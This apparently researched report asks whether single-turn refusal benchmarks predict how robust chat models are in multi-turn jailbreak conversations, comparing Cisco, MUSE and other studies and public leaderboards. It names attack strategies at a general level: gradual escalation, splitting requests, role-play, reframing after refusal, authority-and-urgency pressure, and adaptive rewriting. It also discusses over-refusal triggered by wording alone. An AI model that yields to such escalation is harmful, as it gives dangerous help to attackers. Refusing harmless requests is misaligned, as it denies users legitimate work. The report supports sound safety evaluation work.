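# Does Strong Single-Turn Refusal Predict Robustness Once a Conversation Develops?

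## What do refusal rates, over-refusal scores and attack success rates measure?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. A chat model is a large language model that its developer has trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions. Examples include the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude models. Their training text contains a good deal of dangerous knowledge, so developers also train them to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud and other harms. Researchers test the result with safety benchmarks, which are standard collections of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies.

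Most benchmarks are single-turn tests, which score one model reply to one user prompt. Real users rarely stop after one message, and someone who wants harmful help has reason to keep trying after a refusal. A multi-turn test therefore runs a conversation of several exchanges and scores whether the model gives harmful help at any point or at the end. How far a good single-turn result carries over to a multi-turn test is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what each score counts.

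### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate good replies to example prompts, including refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader (often another model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

Until recently, safety training usually aimed for a yes-or-no decision about the prompt. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper, that this makes refusal brittle, because the model learns when to refuse and not which content is unsafe. They illustrate this with two prompts that ask for identical technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's o3 model refused the more suspiciously worded prompt and answered the neutral one in full.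 One pair can't establish a rate, but it shows why researchers worry about surface triggers, which are words or phrases that set off a refusal whatever the request means.

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training reward to r = h × s, where h measures how helpful a reply is and s measures how well it keeps to the safety policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A complete answer to a dangerous question might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal with h = 0.2 and s = 1 would get 0.2, while a reply that gives safe general information but withholds the operational part might have h = 0.7 and s = 1, and get 0.7. Training therefore favours the last reply. Since a safe reply need not be a refusal, a benchmark that counts only refusals as safe will mark some safe replies as failures.

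### From a prompt to a score

Researchers calculate refusal rates, over-refusal scores and attack success rates in the same way. They send a set of prompts to the model, and a judge (a person or a model) decides whether each reply counts as a refusal or as harmful help. The rate is the share of replies that the judge puts in one category.

Refusal and attack success rates depend a lot on how replies are judged. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used framework for testing attacks and refusals, lists the methods of earlier studies, which included searching replies for set phrases, asking GPT-4, using a trained classifier and, in at least one study, grading by hand. Searching for phrases finds refusals, but it cannot establish that a reply without such a phrase was of any use to an attacker. It can also miss harmful replies that contain a refusal. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable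 5.1 (a system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic describes replies that declined the explicit request and then gave related practical detail. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted many of these as harmful, but a judge that looked only for an apology would have counted them as refusals. *Speak Out of Turn* (Zhou, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) found that even two language models judging the same dialogues can give very different rates.

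Discussions of AI safety often run together four different measurements. An invented model shows how far apart they can be.

Testers first send the model 200 direct requests, which are harmful requests made without disguise. It declines 194, so its refusal rate, the share of harmful requests it declines, is 97%. The testers then turn the same 200 requests into adversarial prompts, each disguised or framed to get past a refusal, and 24 of these obtain the harmful help. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that obtain the help sought, is therefore 12%; a lower rate is safer. The testers next ask 200 harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and the model declines 18, an over-refusal rate of 9%. Finally, they pursue the original 200 requests over conversations of up to ten exchanges and get harmful help in 110, a multi-turn ASR of 55%.

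None of these figures can be calculated from another. The 97% refusal rate does not determine the ASR even on direct requests, because the model may have answered four of the six requests it did not refuse with safe generalities, leaving two harmful replies, or 1%. The over-refusal rate is needed because the other two figures do not measure refusals of harmless requests. A program that answered "no" to every message would have a perfect refusal rate and an ASR of zero in every format, but it would be useless. The refusal rate alone also cannot distinguish a cautious model, which often refuses harmful and harmless requests alike, from one that can tell them apart.

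Real models also show such gaps. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on suicide and self-harm without a system prompt, the standing instructions an application puts before a conversation. The model gave harmless replies to 99.30% of single-turn requests that posed a potential risk and refused none of the harmless ones. It behaved appropriately in only 60% of conversations, plus or minus 14 points. This difference can't be attributed to conversation alone, because the single-turn figure counts replies that did not facilitate harm, while the other counts conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, under a rubric written for that subject.

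### Fixed scripts and adaptive attackers

Tests also differ in whether the attacker adapts. With a fixed script, testers write the messages in advance and send the same ones to every model. An adaptive attacker is a person or program that chooses each message based on the model's earlier replies. According to *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), this matters because an attacker who reads the replies can learn where a defence holds and where it fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have ASRs near zero, and achieved ASRs above 90% against most of them.

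Whether an attacker adapts is separate from how many turns the attack takes. A program can send one prompt, read the refusal, rewrite the prompt and try again in a fresh chat, which makes the attack adaptive even though each chat has a single turn. Testers can also write a ten-message conversation beforehand and send every message regardless of the replies, so a multi-turn test can follow a fixed script. If a study finds a higher ASR in conversation, the cause may be the extra turns, the attacker's new ability to react, or a larger attempt budget (the number of tries, turns or restarts an attacker is allowed).

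OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports static and multi-turn evaluations separately. For the static evaluation, attacker models wrote a fixed set of adversarial prompts under instructions to defeat past GPT models. In the multi-turn evaluation, attackers probe the model and change strategy in response to its answers, and the model succeeds at a budget of n attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. Two earlier models, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, had lower refusal rates on the fixed set. OpenAI calls this expected, because the attackers designed the prompts to break earlier models. That caution is reasonable, and it applies to rankings as well as scores. A newer model may rank higher on a fixed set partly because the prompts weren't designed to break it.

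### What "predicts" can mean

The claim that single-turn refusal predicts robustness in conversation could mean any of three things, and evidence for one may do little to support another.

The claim about level is that a low single-turn ASR implies a low multi-turn ASR. A developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release would want this to be true. The claim about order is that the model that is safer in single-turn tests is also safer in conversation, even if both models do badly. This would be enough for a customer choosing between two models. The claim about items is that if a model has refused a request once, it will refuse it again when the user comes back to it later.

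The order of models can stay the same while the level of their ASRs rises sharply, as when two models with ASRs of 1% and 3% in single-turn tests reach 50% and 70% in conversation. The level can also stay the same while different requests succeed. If 20 of 100 requests succeed as single prompts and an entirely different 20 succeed in conversation, both ASRs are 20%, but a quarter of the 80 requests that failed as single prompts have succeeded in conversation. The item claim is the strongest of the three in one respect, because if every request that fails as a single prompt also fails in conversation, the multi-turn ASR on those requests cannot exceed the single-turn ASR.

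For order, researchers commonly use a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how far two tests put the same models in the same order. Spearman's version, written ρ (rho), is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks in the two tests. A value of 1 means identical orders and −1 means exactly opposite ones. The formula assumes no ties. Here is a made-up case with four models, where rank 1 is the safest:

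| Model | Single-turn ASR | Rank | Multi-turn ASR | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2% | 1 | 60% | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| X | 5% | 2 | 35% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 9% | 3 | 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 20% | 4 | 80% | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Nine of the 24 possible orders of four models would give 0.4 or more, so chance alone would produce at least this moderate level of agreement more than a third of the time. ρ also depends only on how the models rank, not on how high their rates are. Every model in the table is at least four times as easy to attack in conversation, but ρ would be the same if the multi-turn figures were 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% in the same order.

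Model W has the lowest single-turn ASR and the second-highest multi-turn ASR. That looks like a ranking reversal, which occurs when one model is safer than another in one format and less safe in the other, and both differences are larger than sampling error. If testers made 100 attempts per model in each format, the three-point single-turn gap between W and X could easily be due to chance. The single-turn gap between W and Y is probably real, but their ten-point multi-turn gap may not be. With 1,000 attempts, both pairs would count as reversals.

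### Where the question came from

In 2024, several new defences were bringing attack success rates (ASRs) on standard benchmarks close to zero. Zhou and colleagues complained that research on jailbreaks (attacks that get past a model's refusals) had concentrated on single-turn dialogue. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that people attacking over several turns achieved ASRs above 70% against defences with reported ASRs in the single digits against automated single-turn attacks.

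Li and colleagues tested four defences, each applied to the same small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. They hired experienced red teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, and gave each at most 30 minutes per request in an ordinary chat interface. Up to three people could try a request independently. For comparison, they ran six automated single-turn attacks and calculated an ensemble rate, which counts a request as successful if any of the six attacks succeeded on it.

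| Defence | Human, multi-turn ASR | Best automated attack | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The headline contrast, between low success rates for automated attacks and rates above 70% for humans, holds for LAT and CYGNET. Humans stayed well under 70% against RR, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks. The results still count against both the level claim and the item claim for every defense. For RR, the combined success rate of the six automated attacks corresponds to 20 requests and the human rate to 124, so humans succeeded on at least 104 of the 220 requests on which every automated attack had failed.

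The human and ensemble columns agree more closely on how the defences rank (ρ = 0.8), with RR and CYGNET changing places. That swap is weak evidence for the warning Li and colleagues draw from it, that automated ASR should not be used as a proxy for robustness to humans. CYGNET's zeros come from its developers' own paper, and Li and colleagues themselves advise against comparing them directly with the human result because the system prompts may have differed. Without CYGNET, the other three defences keep the same order in both columns, though three is too few to establish much.

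A larger problem with reading the table as a comparison of formats is that the attacker also changed, from a program to a person. The red teamers could adapt and send as many messages as fitted into their half hour. The programs ran with default settings, and two of them could inspect the model's internals, which the humans could not. The difference in grading should have lowered the human figures, because a human success needed approval from the red teamer, a second person and GPT-4o, while an automated one needed approval only from GPT-4o and one human reviewer.

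Of the successful human attacks on the HarmBench requests, 91.62% took more than one turn. Nobody asked the red teamers to try the same requests in a single message, so it is unclear how many of these attacks needed more than one turn. Li and colleagues suggest restricting human attackers to one turn in future work, which would isolate the effect of format for human attacks. The equivalent for automated attacks is to run both formats against the same models, as Cisco did in its later paired studies.

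## Do models that resist single prompts also resist whole conversations?

Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, has published two studies, covering 23 models in total, in which it attacked the same models both with single prompts and in conversation. Both studies recommend the kind of protection Cisco sells, so its interpretations deserve scrutiny. All the models are older than those on sale in December 2026.

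### Eight open-weight models

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model received 1,024 adversarial prompts that Cisco drew at random from its database. The single-turn figure therefore measures how well a model resists disguised requests, not how often it refuses plain ones.

For the multi-turn test, Cisco chose 96 harmful goals and used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, to pursue them in conversations that averaged five to ten turns. The attacker adapted to the replies and used five types of strategy: gradual escalation, splitting a request into parts, role-play, misdirection, and reframing a request after a refusal. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether each conversation achieved its goal. Cisco ran 499 conversations across all the models, or about 62 per model if it divided them evenly.

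| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Zhipu GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
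| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Average | 13.11% | 64.21% | 4.9 |

Every model was easier to attack in conversation than with a single prompt. Cisco describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, although its reported rates give multiples between 1.7 and 8.5. Single-turn ASR badly underestimated the level of multi-turn ASR. Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20b shared the lowest single-turn ASR, 6.35%, but their multi-turn rates were 48 points higher for one model and 33 points higher for the other.

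The order of the models held up better. Cisco did not calculate a rank correlation (ρ), but its rates give a value of about 0.62. Excluding the one pair that tied on single prompts, 20 of the 27 pairs of models kept their order in conversation and seven reversed. Four of those seven involve Gemma-3-1B, which came fifth on single prompts and first in conversation. Without Gemma, ρ rises to about 0.83.

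The 0.83 is not a fair estimate of how well single-turn tests predict the ranking of models over whole conversations, because dropping the worst-fitting model after seeing the results will make almost any two rankings look more alike. It is useful mainly for showing where the two rankings disagree. With only eight models, the 0.62 also falls short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

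In conversation, Gemma had the lowest ASR of the eight models under all five strategies, from 19.80% for role-play to 32.56% for reframing after a refusal. It had looked much weaker against single prompts. Those that manipulated the context of a request succeeded against Gemma 33.7% of the time, almost as often as against Mistral Large-2 (35.8%), yet Mistral's overall ASR in conversation was more than three times Gemma's.

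Chang and colleagues attributed the result to Google's emphasis on alignment, meaning training a model to behave as its developer intends. They inferred this from developers' technical reports and did not test it. By contrast, in *SafeMT* (2025), a benchmark for models that accept images, Gemma 3 models of all sizes had the largest rise in ASR from a single prompt to a two-turn dialogue. Gemma-3-1B is also by far the smallest model in Cisco's group, and it may sometimes have failed to give harmful help because it wasn't able to.

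### Fifteen closed models

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, repeated the comparison on 15 closed models, which customers can use only through a developer's or cloud provider's service. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and, on average, about 466 multi-turn attacks (6,986 across all models). The multi-turn ASR here is the share of attacks that succeeded, and conversations contained nearly five attacks on average, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for the open-weight models.

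Three of the single-turn figures in the table below are calculated from combined scores on Cisco's public leaderboard. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explain that a model's combined score is the plain average of its single-turn and multi-turn resistance, where resistance is 100% minus the ASR. Shvartsman, in *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard*, recorded a combined score of 89.1 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Its multi-turn ASR is 12.18%, so its multi-turn resistance is 87.82. Its single-turn resistance is therefore 2 × 89.1 − 87.82 = 90.38, which gives an ASR of about 9.6%. The same steps give about 9.6% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a check, they give 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, which matches Cisco's figure of 2.19%.

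The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the table shows the range Cisco gives for all Claude models.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | about 9.6% | 12.18% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | about 9.6% | 12.61% |
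| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 2.6% | 12.97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.19–3.64% | 13.36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.19–3.64% | 13.53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |

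A model's attack success rate (ASR) on single prompts again does not indicate how high its ASR will be in conversation, and this time the differences run in both directions. Twelve models were easier to attack in conversation. GPT-5.4's ASR rose ninefold, Claude Opus 4.5's rose fivefold, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. The three Amazon Nova models were harder to attack in conversation, and Nova Lite's ASR fell by 34.74 percentage points.

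A low single-turn ASR still indicated some robustness in conversation. All seven models below 5% on single prompts stayed below 25% in conversation, and the three that exceeded 40% in conversation had all been at 18% or more on single prompts. But these results don't give developers a threshold they can rely on elsewhere, because in the open-weight study, models with single-turn ASRs of 6% and 7% reached between 40% and 54% in conversation.

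A high single-turn ASR was much less informative about a model's robustness in conversation. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning had nearly the same single-turn ASR, at 34.05% and 34.15%, but in conversation Nova was the safest of the 15 models and Grok was the least safe.

### How far the order holds

Cisco published no rank correlation for the closed models either. The correlation (ρ) is about 0.47 for ten of them, excluding the five whose single-turn ASR is derived or known only as a range. Without the three Nova models, it is about 0.86. Single-turn tests therefore seem to rank closed models in roughly the same order as multi-turn tests, except for the Nova models.

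Including the other five models weakens that reading. For all 15, ρ is between 0.47 and 0.51, depending on where Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 fall in their range. Removing the Novas raises it only to between 0.55 and 0.64, well below 0.86. Removing Nova 2 Lite alone raises it slightly more, to between 0.65 and 0.71. Nova Lite and Nova Micro had much lower ASRs in conversation, but they were still in the less safe half of the group in both formats, so they affect the ranking less than their falling ASRs suggest.

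Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the GPT-5.4 family, where the flagship model was harder to attack than Mini and Nano with single prompts but easier to attack in conversation. Its single-turn ASR was 2.74%, against about 9.6% for the other two, but its ASR in conversation was 24.68%, about twice theirs. Sampling error is unlikely to explain either difference.

Thirteen of the models have their own single-turn figure, which gives 77 pairs to compare after excluding the Mini–Nano pair, which is too close to separate. In 26 of these pairs, the model with the lower single-turn ASR has the higher multi-turn ASR. Choosing the model that did better on single prompts would therefore mean choosing the less robust one in conversation about a third of the time, compared with half the time for a random choice.

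The errors are also concentrated in five models. The three Novas and the two smaller GPT-5.4 models appear in 23 of the 26 misordered pairs. The other eight models keep their order in 25 of their 28 pairs. All five are small and cheap, so size is an obvious possible explanation, as it was for Gemma.

Conley and Chang conclude that single-turn performance is "not a reliable proxy for multi-turn resilience". That is right about the level of multi-turn resilience, and a one-in-three error rate is enough to support it for how models rank too, at least for a buyer choosing between only two models. Single-turn results are still informative. They separated most of the larger models fairly well, and a buyer who used them to rule out the worst models would have done better than chance.

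### What changes the size of the gap

Grok 4.1 Fast offers the cleanest comparison in either study, because Cisco tested the same model with reasoning (working through a problem in writing before answering) switched on and off. Turning reasoning on lowered single-turn ASR from 34.15% to 23.98% and multi-turn ASR from 88.30% to 43.47%. The single-turn results correctly showed which setting was safer but gave little indication of how much safer, since the gap was 10 points in single-turn tests and 45 in multi-turn tests. One model isn't enough to show that reasoning generally has this effect, but the size of the gap means that a score for "Grok 4.1 Fast" tells readers little unless the setting is reported with it.

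Attack success depended more on the model than on the attacker's strategy. Against any one open-weight model, the most and least successful strategies differed by at most about 15 points, while under any one strategy the most and least robust models differed by 57 to 73 points. For the closed models, average ASR ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play, but within each strategy the most and least exposed models differed by at least 79 points. Grok without reasoning did badly under all five strategies. So the models' ranking in conversation doesn't seem to depend much on how Cisco mixed its strategies.

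The subject of the requests may matter more. On single prompts, the closed models were weakest on hate speech (27.53%), profanity (26.46%) and specialised advice (23.18%). In conversation, ASRs ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder, though those figures come from only 54 and 75 attacks, respectively, across all the models. A model that readily writes profanity but withholds more dangerous information could look worse on single prompts than in conversation just because the subjects differ.

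In a blog post about the second study, Cisco favours an explanation based on the developers, writing that models with wider gaps between the formats tended to come from labs whose public communications emphasise capability, and models with narrower gaps from labs that emphasise safety. The figures support this only weakly, because the gap also varied widely within the same lab, and the lab's public communications can't explain that variation. GPT-5.4's ASR rose by 22 points in conversation and GPT-5.4 Mini's by about 3, although OpenAI made both. The two settings of Grok 4.1 Fast had gaps of 54 and 19 points.

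The gap between single-turn and multi-turn ASR is also a poor measure of danger. Conley and Chang recommend manually reviewing any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points. Eight of the 15 models meet that condition, including Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn ASR. Claude Opus 4.6 does not, although its multi-turn ASR was twice as high as Nova 2 Lite's. The rule does identify models whose single-turn scores are misleading, but multi-turn ASR is a better guide to how well a model resists attacks over a conversation.

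### An independent comparison of six models

In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models that accept images as well as text, using 200 harmful goals from two public benchmarks. They first sent each goal as a direct request, then had GPT-4o pursue the same goals over up to ten turns using two strategies. One began harmlessly and escalated gradually. The other pressed from the first message with claims of authority and urgency. GPT-5.2 judged the replies. The ASRs in this table count only full compliance with the harmful request.

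| Model | Single-turn refusal rate | Single-turn ASR | ASR, gradual escalation | ASR, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 2.0% | 13% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 4.5% | 27% | 9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97% | 2.0% | 34% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 3.0% | 28% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 6.5% | 50% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99% | 0.5% | 20% | 72% |

Qwen2.5-Omni looked the safest model on direct requests by both refusal rate and ASR, but it was the least safe by a wide margin under high pressure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused fewer direct requests than three of the other five models, yet the high-pressure strategy never got it to comply fully. The two models clearly swap order between direct requests and high pressure when direct requests are ranked by refusal rate. Their single-turn ASRs are too close to rank with any confidence, because 0.5% and 2.0% of 200 goals are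 one success and four.

In the table, single-turn ASR correlates with ASR under the escalation strategy at a ρ of about 0.61, close to the value for Cisco's open-weight models. For the high-pressure strategy, ρ is about −0.09, which is effectively no correlation. Results under the two conversational strategies correlate only weakly with each other, at about 0.37. With only six models, this is weak evidence against the idea that each model has a single level of conversational robustness that a single-turn test could predict. Model rankings were more consistent across Cisco's five strategies, perhaps because none of them relied on open pressure from the start.

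Wang and colleagues also tried an attack that was adaptive but not conversational. GPT-4o rewrote a prompt up to ten times in response to the judge's scores, and the target model received each version without the earlier ones. Averaged over the six models, this attack got full compliance on about 75% of goals, compared with about 28% for each of the conversational strategies. A model that does well on one direct request can therefore still do badly against repeated single prompts, so some of the weakness found in multi-turn tests may come from the attacker being able to adapt and retry.

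Attack success also depends on the attacker's ability. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker on a subset of 50 goals, the average ASR rose from 25% to 69% for gradual escalation and from 25% to 40% for high pressure. Cisco used GPT-3.5 Turbo to attack the open-weight models, so its results may well understate how often a more capable attacker would succeed.

### Fixed conversations

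Two studies by other teams used fixed scripts instead of adaptive attackers. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on 715 single prompts and 100 four-turn conversations about risks to Chinese teenagers. It scored replies from −2 (clearly enabling a risk) to +2 (safe and helpful). The models' average scores in the two formats were correlated (ρ = 0.732), but some models changed rank considerably. GLM-4-32B rose from sixth on single prompts to first in conversation, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. Because the scores reward helpfulness, part of the correlation may reflect the general quality of the models' answers.

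Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.3, on 500 three-turn medical conversations. In each, a user describes a serious condition, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for help with medication, then sends two follow-up questions. Jamil and Schmitt compared how often each model gave unsafe guidance in its first reply with how often it gave unsafe guidance later in conversations where its first reply was safe. The two rates were correlated across models (ρ = 0.81), though four of the 28 pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on the second rate.

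Both values are higher than any the adaptive attacks produced before the worst-fitting models were excluded. We would expect this if an adaptive attacker finds each model's particular weakness, while a fixed script presents the same challenge to every model. The studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this explanation.

The medical conversations also bear on the claim about items, because they follow the same case from one turn to the next. Of 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 1,789 (61.4%) later produced unsafe guidance. Grok 4.3 had the lowest rate (24.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest (96.2%). Most of the failures came at the first follow-up. GPT-4o judged the replies, and its labels matched those agreed on by two physicians 94.3% of the time. The follow-ups differed from the first request. Some asked what doctors usually prescribe, for example,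 or put the question hypothetically. But the user was still pursuing the same plan, and a safe first reply did not guarantee that the model's later replies would be safe.

Longer interactions do not always weaken refusal, however. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares refusal after one exchange with refusal over many steps for eight models working as agents that use software tools to carry out a task. The two rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average, with four models refusing more often over many steps and four less often. The extra steps in such tasks come largely from the model's own tool use, whereas in Cisco's conversations another model used each new turn to try to get past the last refusal.

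## Do current leaderboards and developers' reports give conversations a separate score?

Most of the public safety leaderboards available in December 2026 do not score conversations separately. The AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis presents its Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, which tests models and runs public attack competitions, gives the chance that an attack will succeed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to break them reliably. The security vendors Cisco and F5 Labs also have leaderboards, the latter called the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*.

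| Leaderboard | What the main score measures | Separate score for conversations? | Over-refusal in the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | Not in the headline results | Yes |
| Gray Swan (chemical and biological misuse) | Chance of a successful attack per attempt | No, one score covers both formats | No |
| FAR.AI | Cost of finding a reusable attack | No | No |
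| Cisco | Average resistance to single-turn and multi-turn attacks | Measured separately, then averaged | No |
| F5 Labs | Resistance to common attacks | No, but there is a second score for multi-step agent tasks | No |

### A combined score for refusing and answering

The Safety Index combines four public evaluations (FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA) with AA-Safety-Adversarial, which Artificial Analysis developed itself. Models receive harmful and harmless requests about the same types of harm. The score is a mean of the share of harmful requests the model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, weighted toward refusal. A model that refuses everything on a sensitive subject therefore loses points on the harmless requests.

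Models that behave quite differently can still get the same score. If, for example, refusal counted twice as much as answering in a simple average, a model that refused 98% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score (2 × 98 + 80) / 3 = 92. So would a model that refused 89% and answered 98%. Yet the first model refuses ten times as many harmless requests as the second, and the second fails to refuse more than five times as many harmful ones as the first. Artificial Analysis also plots the refusal rate on its own, which helps to tell such models apart. Scale Labs, whose FORTRESS benchmark is the basis of one of the five evaluations, ranks models by the risk in their replies and prints each model's over-refusal score beside it. That is more useful for checking whether a safe-looking model is merely cautious.

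The index provides much less information about conversations. AA-Safety-Adversarial tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques, but some of these, such as disguising a request, can be done in a single message. If others take several turns, a combined score can't show how a model did on them. The charts that open the launch article show the index, its open-weight version, and the index and refusal rate plotted against intelligence, but none of them separates single-turn from multi-turn results.

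Artificial Analysis calls this version a starting point and plans to add more sophisticated techniques. It began with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, leaving areas such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and manipulative design for later. This makes grading easier, because there is little dispute about whether the model should have refused, but it postpones testing for some of the harms most likely to build up over a long conversation.

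HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, sends 81 models the 400 harmful requests in *HarmBench* directly, without the original framework's 16 attack methods. It also runs Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, which pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones that resemble them. The lab's catalogue marks HarmBench as saturated, meaning that scores have bunched so close to the top that they no longer separate the better models. The order of those models is then mostly noise and can't predict their order on any other test.

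### One misuse score for both formats

Gray Swan's tracker does include conversations. Its chemical and biological benchmarks each cover 54 models and use both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, but the published score is one figure, the chance of a break within one attempt. A break here is an attack that gets past the safeguards. Three models released in November 2026 had these results:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
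|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The two OpenAI models did better than Google's on both subjects. The differences between Astra and Sol are small enough that they may be sampling error.

None of these figures shows whether a model is weaker in conversation. A model with an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% on single prompts and 10% in conversation would score 5.5% if the benchmark used equal numbers of each. A model with an ASR of 5.5% in both formats would get the same score. The score also depends on the mix of attacks. If nine in ten were single prompts, the first model would score 1.9%. A developer could improve this score by fixing single-turn weaknesses alone, and readers couldn't tell from the score that the ASR in conversation hadn't changed.

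A rate per attempt also looks reassuring partly because it allows the attacker only one try. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 13% over ten attempts and 76% over 100. Real attempts aren't independent, since repeating a failed approach may achieve nothing, while an adaptive attacker can learn from each refusal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. That finding fits the multi-turn results from Cisco and others, although sustained pressure could mean more turns, more attempts or both.

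Gray Swan's public competitions, called the Arena, count each user message as an attempt, so their break rates can understate how often an attacker succeeds within a conversation. An attacker who got harmful help only on the tenth and last message of every conversation would succeed in all of them but have a break rate of 10% per attempt. In the November 2026 contest, the rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest of 24 models to break, to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. In one Arena tally, participants made 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants achieved any break, so the average is a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do.

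Faisal also reports that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and sells private evaluations to AI developers. The tracker would be much more useful here if Gray Swan published separate rates for single-turn and multi-turn attacks, which it should be able to do because it already runs both.

### The cost of a reliable attack

FAR.AI instead scores each model by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak with its tools, so a higher score means a better-defended model. A jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. FAR.AI built a program that combines known attack components in many ways and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models.

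In July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. For Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and finding one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. By that estimate, the two strongest models were at least 240 times as expensive to break as Grok 4.5.

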